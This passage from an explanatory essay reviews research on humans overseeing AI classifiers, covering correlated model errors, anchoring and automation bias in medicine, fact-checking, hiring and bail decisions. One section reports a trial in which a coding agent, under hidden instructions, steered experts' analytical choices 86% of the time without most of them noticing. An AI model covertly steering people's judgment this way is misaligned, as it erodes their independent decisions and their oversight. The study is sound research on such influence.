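*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared five language models with physicians on 2,133 written cases, using 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses that the physicians had given. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list of five, an individual physician named it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. That is close to the 37% for crowdworkers, but more impressive, because a physician is unlikely to guess the correct diagnosis by luck. Four of the five models were still more accurate than the average physician.

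### What happens as models improve

The opportunity is the machine's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors that people get right. A better machine has a lower error rate by definition. The next table shows the effect of lowering it if people still get 37% of the machine's errors right, as in Shi and colleagues' study, and still get 76% of the other items right.

| Machine's accuracy | Opportunity | Risk | Harmful switches available for each useful one |
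|---|---|---|---|
| 65.3% | 12.7% | 15.5% | 1.2 |
| 90% | 3.7% | 21.4% | 6 |
| 99% | 0.4% | 23.5% | 64 |

As the machine becomes more accurate, there is less to gain from adding a human, and it becomes much harder to tell when to use the human's answer. When the machine is 65% accurate, choosing between their answers slightly better than chance can make the pair more accurate than the machine alone. At 99%, there are 64 harmful switches to the human's answer for every useful one.

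The share of errors that people can correct may also fall as models improve. Shi and colleagues tested three models on the same items, which allows a rough check. On the household robot tasks, the small open model Qwen 3.5 9B was right 77% of the time, Sonnet 78% and Gemini 84%. People were right on 60% of Qwen's errors, 46% of Sonnet's and 42% of Gemini's. On factual questions, where Gemini was more accurate than Sonnet, people were right on 53% of Sonnet's errors but only 38% of Gemini's. On the deception questions, the share was between 27% and 28% for all three models. Three models from different companies can't establish a trend, but on some tasks better models seem to avoid the errors that people would have caught.

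A randomised trial with 70 clinicians shows the position with a strong model. In *From Tool to Teammate*, an AI system scored 90% on diagnostic cases by itself. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% or 85% when they worked with the system, depending on whether they or the AI gave the first opinion. The trial found augmentation but no sign of synergy. (The gap between the pairs and the AI alone was not statistically significant.)

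A classifier that is 99% accurate still makes 10,000 errors in a million decisions, and people in the table's last row would be right on about 3,700 of them. Finding those cases may be worth a lot of effort if they include credible threats or large frauds, but the organisation needs a way to find them that doesn't depend on people reading everything and overruling the machine whenever they disagree.

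### Could a second model replace the person?

A second model is cheaper than a human reviewer and can check every item, but it is more likely to repeat the first model's mistakes. On Shi and colleagues' test items, the correlation in correctness was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 between people and either model. Always choosing the correct answer when at least one of the two was right would have scored 74.9% for Sonnet and Gemini, and 79.1% for Sonnet and people. Gemini was slightly more accurate than people on these items, but people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

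Much larger comparisons of models support the same conclusion. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

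Yes-or-no detection allows only one wrong answer per item, so models' errors can differ only in which items they get wrong. This is hard to judge from how often models agree, because accurate models agree often even when their errors are unrelated. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of items. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this kind of chance agreement and still found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

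Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Shared errors partly explain the lower score, but an equal vote also lets weak models outvote a strong one. The 98.4% is less remarkable than it seems, because at least one of 15 random guessers would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions. Shared errors may not be detectable from the models' confidence either. In a small test in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), models from two companies tended to be confident in the wrong answers they shared.

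People can improve the accuracy of even a group of models. When Zöller and colleagues added one or more physicians to a combination of all five of their models, the diagnoses became more accurate. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the gain may be smaller now. To compare reviewers with a second model as partners for its classifier, an organisation can have both separately judge a random sample of items without seeing the classifier's answers. The better partner is the one whose corrections the organisation can identify at an acceptable cost. This may not be the partner that is more accurate alone or that could correct more of the classifier's errors.

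## How the machine's answer anchors the reviewer

A reviewer can correct a classifier's mistake only by disagreeing with it, and people disagree less often after seeing its answer. In Shi and colleagues' study, raters who had seen Sonnet's candidate answers corrected far fewer of its errors than raters working alone.

Seeing the machine's answer can affect a reviewer in three ways. First, the reviewer's judgment can shift towards the answer, which is called anchoring. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this effect in 1974, and it also happens without machines. In a meeting, for example, later estimates tend to move towards the first number mentioned. Second, the reviewer can rely on the answer instead of searching for evidence, as when a radiologist sees that the program found no tumour and stops looking. Third, the reviewer can put less effort into the whole job, because someone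 who expects the machine to be right has less reason to study any case closely. All three can lead to automation bias, in which the reviewer follows the machine although other available evidence shows it to be wrong, but they may need different remedies. Asking for the reviewer's opinion first forces a search for evidence, but the reviewer can still abandon that opinion when the machine disagrees.

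### Measuring the effects

To measure the pull, researchers ask for an answer, show the machine's, and ask again. In the earlier notation, with H as the person's first answer and F as the final one, the pull is

Pr(F = A | H ≠ A),

the share of disagreements in which the reviewer goes over to the machine's side. Going over isn't harmful in itself, since a more accurate machine usually deserves to win. The harmful part is

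Pr(F ≠ X | H = X, A ≠ X),

the share of cases in which a reviewer who was right, against a machine that was wrong, ends up wrong. People also change their minds simply because they get a second look, so a careful experiment counts how often they switch when the machine agrees with them.

Asking reviewers for their answer before and after they see the machine's advice misses most of any reduction in how thoroughly they search, because they have already searched by the time the advice arrives. Eye-tracking can detect that reduction, and time per case gives a rough measure of effort.

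Researchers measure the total harm by planting wrong advice and comparing people's accuracy with their accuracy on the same items without advice. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, first without AI and then three times with sham AI results that were wrong on 12 of the X-rays. This comparison measures the three effects together but can't separate them. Without the unaided session, researchers couldn't tell whether people did badly on the planted errors because of the advice or because those cases were hard.

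### Wrong advice on medical images

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that radiologists graded correctly:

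| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Beginners did almost as well as experts when the suggestions were right, but much worse than experts when the suggestions were wrong. A hospital that tested the tool only with correct suggestions would have had little reason to worry about its beginners. Even the very experienced radiologists graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

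Diagnostic Imaging reports that Dratsch and colleagues didn't test the radiologists without the AI, so the gap between the columns combines the harm of wrong suggestions with the help of right ones. A pilot experiment in mammography, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, gives a rough estimate of each effect. Radiologists were right on 61% of decisions when they did not consult the AI, 78% when its suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Compared with no consultation, a right suggestion raised accuracy by about 17 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by about 33.

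Because a wrong suggestion did about twice as much harm as a right one did good, the AI had to be right fairly often before it helped at all. If p is its accuracy, the advice breaks even when

78p + 28(1 − p) = 61,

which gives p = 0.66. The AI was right 73% of the time, so consulting it raised accuracy only slightly, to 65%. The calculation treats the decisions made without the AI as a fair baseline, which they may not be if radiologists chose when to consult it.

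Experience protected readers better in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers assessed 20 scans with and without an AI that sometimes marked an aneurysm where there was none. For scans with these false alarms, inexperienced readers gave a rating of "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. With so few readings, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on the very experienced readers.

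Reviewers know where to look when the machine raises a false alarm, but they have no such cue when it misses a tumour, and its answer then seems to replace their own search. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which the median radiologist's recall fell from 71% to 39% when the AI's prompt missed the cancer. Eye-tracking showed that radiologists fixed their gaze less often and for less time in those cases, so some of them probably never saw the evidence that contradicted the AI.

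### A machine that gradually fails

A classifier can also break down while it is in use. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice an AI getting steadily worse. The 48 participants, all described as physicians, were 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents and 11 experienced physicians. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its answers so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten.

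Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own. Researchers call the second procedure cognitive forcing, because it makes people think about the case before they can rely on the AI.

With the AI's help, participants were right 81% of the time on the first ten recordings, compared with 90% for the AI alone. On the last ten they were right 58% of the time. By then the AI's accuracy had fallen below theirs, so they were catching some of its errors, but from the second block onwards they did worse than the unaided answers of the group that judged first. Those unaided answers didn't become significantly less accurate during the experiment, so the aided participants' accuracy fell because of the AI's advice, not because the recordings got harder.

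Judging first did not help on the last ten recordings, where the AI was always wrong. Participants who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's were right 52% of the time, against 65% for those who saw its answer first. Because only two answers were possible, the final answers of those who judged first matched the AI's on 48% of recordings. Schlicker and colleagues report a significant interaction between group and block, but the evidence for this 13-point gap is weaker than it looks. The gap amounts to little more than one recording in ten, and its standard error, calculated from the published standard deviations, is about 7 percentage points. The study gives good reason to doubt that judging first helps when the machine is failing, but only weak reason to think it does harm.

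A loss of confidence may explain why people gave up answers that were better than the machine's. In the group that judged first, confidence in the unaided answers fell from block to block, although those answers were as accurate as before. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale while its accuracy went from 90% to zero. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants who kept disagreeing with a supposedly 96% accurate machine began to doubt themselves. After the experiment, only six of the 48 said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

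A real fault would probably be subtler than ten wrong answers in a row. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording as an extra sign of malfunction, so they can't say how much of the final drop came from the wrong answers alone. Participants who judged first saw the same mismatched pictures when they gave their unaided answers. For hospitals, tracking a classifier's results across many patients is still an easier way to find out that it has broken down than hoping doctors will notice.

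### Less effort with a better machine

If people put in less effort when they trust a machine more, a better machine could lead to worse joint decisions. The best-known evidence comes from Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who hired 181 recruiters to judge 44 job applications for mathematical ability. The correct answers came from an international skills test. Some recruiters worked alone, some had an AI that was right 75% of the time, and others had one that was right 85% of the time. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application and, according to popular accounts, made worse decisions.

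That last claim is shaky. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated from the working paper's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time alone, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. The recruiters with the better AI did significantly worse only on a measure that used how confident they were in each decision, and that difference was barely significant.

The accuracy figures are also inconsistent with recruiters blindly following the better AI, which would have made them right 85% of the time. Their accuracy was 74.4%, so they must have departed from its advice on at least one application in ten, mostly when it was right. Collins likewise observes that they deferred to the AI too little. Low effort can evidently produce careless disagreement as well as careless agreement, and here the disagreement lowered accuracy.

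The cause of the reduced effort is also uncertain. Some recruiters read that their tool had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while others read that theirs had performed "well" and made "some". Either this wording or the stated accuracy could have made people relax. Collins doubts that the difference in decision quality would replicate but is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort. A single session also can't show how months of reduced effort affect a recruiter's skill.

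### Judgment calls without a right answer

The strongest anchoring in any of these experiments appeared in a task where no answer was wrong. In October 2026 Anthropic published *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin of 50 analysts experienced in estimating cause and effect from data. Each analyst worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate whether an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, and then had to recommend expanding or ending the programme.

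The analysis involved several choices that experts could reasonably make either way (listed in Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). For instance, the analysts had to decide whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and whether to count every farm equally or weight farms by production. For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option and not to distort the data. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips.

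On the four analytical choices, they took the agent's side 86% of the time. Chance would give 50%, so the size of the effect is easier to see from the coin flip. If a share f of analysts follow the agent whichever way it leans, its lean changes the probability of choosing a given option by

f − (1 − f) = 2f − 1,

which is 72 percentage points when f is 0.86. It is as if the coin had settled 72% of the choices and the analysts had made the other 28% without regard to it.

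Much of this influence may have come before analysts had formed an opinion. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent stated its view before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of decisions. When analysts had already taken a side, 60% switched if the agent disagreed, compared with about 7% if it agreed. Having an opinion first did little to protect these experts, as with the doctors who used the failing machine.

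Few analysts recognised the influence. In their written justifications, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. So an organisation can't measure anchoring by asking reviewers how much they relied on the machine.

The 86% agreement rate doesn't measure error, because both options were defensible. For the same reason, there was no automation bias in the strict sense, and an analyst with no strong view lost nothing by agreeing with the agent. The agent also argued for its side over about an hour of joint work, whereas a fraud classifier usually displays a score. The effect on the final recommendation was much smaller, about 17 points, and could have been chance. However, the four assigned leans together predicted 82% of the recommendations,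 compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

The agent may even have improved the work overall. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports serious flaws in 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. If analysts weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, other differences between the groups could explain some of these results.

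The trial is relevant to detection mainly in borderline cases, where the rules leave reviewers to use their own judgment. Without a coin flip, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of test runs. Many people who consult the same model would probably drift toward the same answers, so their agreement would be poor evidence that they had each judged independently.

### Explanations and first answers

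The most popular remedy has been to explain the machine's answer, in the hope that people will spot bad reasoning and reject the conclusion. For example, a system might show a fraud analyst which features of a payment raised its score. But *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies, including Bansal and colleagues (2021), as evidence that explanations and confidence scores don't reliably help people decide when to trust a machine, and can make over-reliance worse. Explanations that set out the case for both answers reduced over-reliance but made people more likely to ignore good advice.

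An ordinary explanation gives reasons for the machine's answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. When the answer is wrong, the explanation helps only if the reviewer can find the flaw in it, which may take as much knowledge as judging the case from scratch. Otherwise, it gives the reviewer another reason to agree.

After the mammography study, Dratsch suggested related remedies, according to the Radiological Society of North America. They included showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Jain and colleagues later tested something close to showing probabilities, which could let a reviewer discount uncertain answers, but it did not work.

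Making people answer before they see the machine's answer has better theoretical support. Accepting a machine's answer saves the effort of checking it, so over-reliance can be rational. That saving disappears once people have worked out their own answer. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that this and similar forms of cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance, though the same approach failed in the heart-sound study.

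The two results are compatible. Forcing people to think first removes laziness as a reason to follow the machine, but not the belief that the machine knows better, and the doctors had been told it was 96% accurate. If this is right, judging first should work best for reviewers who have good reason to trust their own answers, but nobody seems to have tested that directly. Even if judging first never changes a final decision, it is useful because it leaves a record of what the reviewer thought before seeing the machine's answer. In the heart-sound study, those first answers were better than the final ones as soon as the AI began to fail.

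### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most thorough test discussed here of what to show reviewers. The task was to check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, and labels from high-quality human raters served as the answer key. Their AI fact-checker broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about it and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict.

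The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences. Online workers without help were right 75.1% of the time individually, and a majority vote of several workers was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using people's answers on those 280 sentences and the AI's on the rest gave 89.3% overall, which was better than either alone. The researchers picked the 62% cut-off because it did well on these same sentences, so the gain over the AI might be a little smaller on new ones.

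Jain and colleagues also tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences that were hardest for it. This was a severe test because the AI was less accurate on those sentences than the people it was helping. The researchers split a pool of workers into ten groups averaging 72 people. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 sentences for four of the groups.

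| What people saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | significantly worse than no help |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | significantly worse than no help |

Only search results with quoted evidence raised overall accuracy significantly. The full output helped more when the AI was right, but people also followed it when it was wrong. The AI was right on about 60% of these sentences, so a loss of about 22 points on the ones it got wrong is enough to cancel a gain of 15 points on the ones it got right.

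A verdict shown alone did not significantly increase people's errors. Errors increased when the verdict came with either its reasoning or a confidence score. The reasoning supported the verdict and had the usual drawback of explanations. The effect of the confidence score is more puzzling, because the score was fairly well calibrated and was low on these sentences, so seeing "low (60%)" should have made people wary. But to use the score properly, people had to compare it with their own chance of being right, which was about 70%, and they had no obvious way of knowing that. Anyone who felt unsure could reasonably have taken 60% as better than a guess.

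Quoted evidence shortens the reviewer's search but leaves them to reach their own conclusion, so there is no answer to anchor them. Jain and colleagues point out that the AI may find the right passage but draw the wrong conclusion from it, in which case a reviewer who sees only the passage can still get it right.

They also tried showing two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. This avoided over-reliance, but people did no better than without help even when the AI was right, and significantly worse than with evidence alone. 凤凰网 reports that Herdağdelen and colleagues propose much the same thing for AI agents, and also suggest asking for the user's view first. Evidence from fact-checking and heart sounds suggests that neither method dependably improves accuracy, though both might still make people more aware of the choice they are making.

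A further round gathered enough answers to take majority votes among people who had evidence. The votes were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. That is 3.6 points above the AI alone, or nearly 70 more sentences judged correctly.

The evidence may not account for all of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. The 89.3% came from unaided people in the first round, while the people who saw the evidence came later from the same pool, and some had practised in between. In a final round, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% at the start. Combining their majority votes with the AI's answers gave 90.3%, with fewer votes per sentence than in the first round, which if anything lowered the figure.

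By then the quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference. The full output, with verdict and confidence, had left overall accuracy about the same for less practised people, but now it lowered the odds of a right answer by roughly a quarter. Jain and colleagues put this down to the raters' improvement. A beginner gains from being shown the relevant passage, but a practised checker can find it alone. The verdict pulls both towards the same 60% accuracy, so the practised checker, who starts out more accurate, loses more. Another possibility is that weaker raters had dropped out, which would raise average accuracy even if no one had improved.

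A display that helps new staff in a trial can later harm the decisions of a more skilled team. To catch this, an organisation could regularly withhold the machine's output on a random sample of cases with known answers, and compare reviewers' accuracy with and without the output.

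## When reviewers overrule the classifier

A reviewer who accepts every answer the classifier gives leaves its accuracy unchanged. All the gains and losses come from overruling. In a yes-or-no decision, each overruling either corrects an error or creates one. If a reviewer overrules n cases and is right in a share q of them, the number of correct decisions changes by

qn − (1 − q)n = (2q − 1)n.

When both kinds of error cost the same, overruling therefore raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right in more than half of the cases overruled. (With three or more possible answers, both parties can be wrong, so the reviewer only has to be right more often than the classifier in those cases.)

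Suppose a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer overrules 150 of its answers, 60 of them correctly. The reviewer corrects 60 errors and creates 90, so the number of correct decisions falls to 870.

This reviewer has real skill. They are right in 40% of the cases they overrule, while someone who overruled cases at random would be right in 10%. They also correct 60 of the classifier's 100 errors and spoil only one in ten of its correct answers. But the classifier gets 900 cases right, so the reviewer introduces 90 errors, more than the 60 they correct.

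When misses and false alarms do unequal harm, the break-even point shifts in opposite directions for the two kinds of overruling. A reviewer who dismisses a flag removes a false alarm if right and causes a miss if wrong. If a miss does k times as much harm as a false alarm, dismissing flags reduces expected harm only when q, the probability that the reviewer is right to overrule, is above k/(k + 1). A reviewer who flags an item that the classifier passed prevents a miss if right and adds a false alarm if wrong, so flagging reduces expected harm only when q is above 1/(k + 1).

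| Harm of a miss, in false alarms | Share right needed when dismissing flags | Share right needed when flagging passed items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 20% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 25 | 96% | 4% |

In the earlier example of 10,000 posts, the reviewer dismissed about 463 flags and was right 96% of the time, so review stopped being worthwhile once a miss was about 25 times as bad as a false alarm. When a miss is nine times as bad, a reviewer who is right in 40% of overrulings does good by flagging items the classifier passed, but does harm by dismissing its flags. An organisation that combines both kinds of overruling in one rate can't tell whether its reviewers are doing good or harm.

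### Confident accusations

Untrained people distinguish lies from truth about as well as chance, so they have little basis for overruling a good lie detector. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, tested whether people overrule one anyway. They analysed the answers of 373 people who read accounts of operations, car accidents and missed deadlines, half of them deceptive. Each account came with an invented classifier's verdict on a slider from −50 (a lie) to +50 (the truth), and participants gave their own verdict on an identical slider. The classifier was right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other.

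The better classifier scored 0.90 and the people guided by it 0.76. These scores measure how well each separated true accounts from lies, with chance at 0.5, and are not percentages of correct answers. With the weaker classifier, people scored 0.57 and the classifier 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance. The measure can fall when people only reorder the scores, without changing any verdict from "lie" to "truth". Loconte and colleagues think the drop was too large for reordering alone to explain and that participants reversed many verdicts, but they don't report how many.

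Participants moved the better classifier's "lie" verdicts about 17 points towards "truth" on average, and its "truth" verdicts only about 3 points towards "lie". They moved furthest from confident "lie" verdicts. This is partly because a verdict near the end of the slider leaves more room to move away from it. But the scale can't explain all of it, because across both groups, the size of moves away from "truth" verdicts hardly varied with confidence.

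Confidence was also no guide to accuracy in this experiment, because the researchers assigned it at random. The reviewers' mistake was to reject accusations from a classifier that was nearly always right at every confidence level.

Participants who thought they could outperform the classifier moved further from its verdicts. Loconte and colleagues also suggest that people avoid calling someone a liar because a false accusation has bad social consequences. If an accusation is right 89% of the time, clearing the writer is right 11% of the time, so under the break-even rule clearing the writer makes sense only if a false accusation is at least eight times as bad as a missed lie. Some people may see it that way, but nothing was at stake for participants or writers, so the experiment doesn't show whether participants strongly disliked false accusations or were overconfident.

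### Outcomes that nobody sees

In an experiment, researchers know the right answer to every case, but in courts and companies, the decision often determines whether anyone can learn it. A judge can find out whether a defendant would miss a court date or commit a crime before trial only by releasing them. An employer sees the work only of the applicants it hires, and a bank that blocks a payment may never learn whether it was genuine. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) called this the selective labels problem.

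Evaluating an algorithm only on the people judges released can make it look safer or more dangerous than it is. Suppose an algorithm would release 100 people with low risk scores, but judges detain 20 of them after noticing signs of danger. An evaluation based on the other 80 leaves out the riskiest 20, so the algorithm looks safer than it is. If the judges instead detained 20 harmless people, the algorithm would look more dangerous than it is.

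Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, addressed the problem by comparing judges in a large US city. Chance largely determines which judge on a shift gets a case there, so judges see similar defendants but release different shares of them. The researchers took all defendants below a given risk score and plotted each judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct (missing a court date or being arrested again) among those released. They then extended the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone below that score went free, as they would if the algorithm decided.

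The researchers repeated this for many cut-off scores and compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. A judge therefore does worse in this comparison for detaining the wrong people, but not simply for being stricter than the algorithm.

The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. Judges overruled the algorithm in 18% of cases. They rejected 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. The misconduct rate among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher, on average, than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had picked the same number of defendants at random.

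Angelova and colleagues point out that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9% to 14.7%. But the number who committed misconduct would have risen, because more defendants would have been released. Out of every 100 defendants, the judges released 83, of whom about 13 committed misconduct. If all 100 had been released, nearly 15 would have done so. The comparison shows how poorly the judges chose whom to detain, but it doesn't show that detention prevented no misconduct.

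The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of evidence that its score left out. They overruled it about as often as the others did, so a low overruling rate is not a sign of skill. Experience did not predict which judges beat the algorithm, though former police officers were less likely to do so. The estimate of 10% has a standard error of about six percentage points, so the true share could be close to zero or above 20%. But differences between judges persisted. Among 54 judges with enough cases, the correlation between performance in the first and second halves of their cases was 0.64, after allowing for noise.

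The results depend on how far the lines can be extended. In a more cautious version of the analysis, the researchers extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and used best-case and worst-case limits beyond that point. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

### Managers and hiring tests

Managers who overruled a hiring test more often also got worse results. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) followed 15 firms that used a test to rate applicants for low-skilled service jobs green, yellow or red. New employees stayed about 25% longer after the firms introduced the test. Managers could still hire whomever they liked. The researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired someone with a lower rating while an applicant with a higher one went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the possible exceptions.

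When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation above average, their hires stayed 6% to 7% less time. Retention matters to these firms because the typical employee left after 99 days, and the first several weeks were paid training. Where the firms measured output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that exceptions brought in faster workers, which might have justified the shorter stays.

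Selective labels were a problem here too, because nobody knows how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. But some applicants whom a manager passed over were hired in a later month. Among them, greens stayed about 14% longer and yellows about 12% longer than the reds whom managers had hired ahead of them. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could easily be chance.

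The firms' records don't include job offers, so a green applicant who turned down a job looks the same as one whom the manager rejected. The pattern held in groups with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where refusals are less likely to explain a lower-rated hire. The evidence comes from comparing managers who made many exceptions with managers who made few, so it supports making fewer exceptions but doesn't show that making none would be best.

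### A trial in which the judge did better

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, reflects more favourably on human judgment. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases in which a judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the person go without a deposit. The judge saw a risk tool's recommendation in a randomly selected group of cases. The judge's decision differed from the tool's in about 30% of cases without the recommendation and just under 25% with it. Seeing the recommendation did not noticeably change the share of wrong decisions.

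Randomisation gives both groups about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If the judge correctly gives a bond to two more of these people per hundred cases in one group, the judge must have set needless bail for two fewer. Researchers can therefore calculate the difference in needless bail between the groups, even though nobody can directly count the total in either one.

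The trial never let the tool decide alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only put upper and lower limits on how its decisions would have compared with the judge's. Even so, the tool would clearly have set more needless bail. In cases where the judge didn't see its advice, the tool recommended cash bail about 36% of the time, and the judge set it 25% of the time. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai and colleagues' first analysis of the trial, also suggested that the recommendations were too severe unless a county considers missed hearings and new crimes very serious.

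Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated how bad needless bail must be, relative to the outcome it is meant to prevent, for an unaided judge to be a better choice than the tool. If the aim is to prevent missed hearings, the judge is better once needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed hearing. If the aim is to prevent violent crime, the judge is better once needless bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a violent crime. Below those ratios, the data don't show which is better, and the results didn't favour the tool at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

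In one of the two bail studies, Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm that released the same share of people, so only the choice of people mattered. In the other, from Dane County, the tool and the judge could also differ in how strict they were. A tool can rank people by risk better than a judge and still make worse decisions because its threshold is too low. When reviewers keep overruling a classifier in the same direction, an organisation should check the threshold before concluding that the reviewers have better judgement or are disobeying instructions.

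### Aversion, appreciation and the label "AI"

The best-known explanation for excessive overruling is algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even if they had also seen it outperform a person. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, in which people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The findings are compatible if people start out trusting algorithms and lose that trust when they see errors.

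If so, checking flags is likely to make reviewers averse to the classifier. In the example of 10,000 posts, about 85% of the flags that reach the reviewer are wrong, and the reviewer never sees the 9,405 innocent posts that the classifier correctly passed. Someone who reviews such a queue all day could easily become too quick to dismiss correct flags.

An experiment with Greek teachers found that the label "AI" can also lead reviewers to overrule too rarely. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 teachers a pupil's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, randomly attributed to a colleague or to an AI system, and asked what mark the exercise deserved. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out. It was 8 for some teachers, making the proposed mark too harsh, and 2 for others,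 making it too lenient.

When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks were off from the fair mark by an average of 1.38 points if they thought a colleague had proposed it and 1.58 points if they thought an AI had, a difference of about 14%. Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 22% after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics. When the proposed mark was too lenient, it made no significant difference whether teachers thought it came from a colleague or an AI.

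The proposed mark mattered much more than its label. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would miss the fair mark by three points. By that measure, teachers removed only about half of a harsh error and even less of a lenient one, although they had the right answer in front of them. This is the anchoring described in the previous section, and it also occurred with a colleague's mark.

Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect of the label mainly to teachers seeing a harsh AI as competent. That explanation is doubtful, because the teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both the harsh and the lenient versions. People also don't defer to harsh machines in general, since participants in the lie-detection experiment resisted the classifier most when it accused someone of lying. An organisation can't predict from the label alone whether its reviewers will overrule too much or too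 little.

### Limits, reasons and feedback

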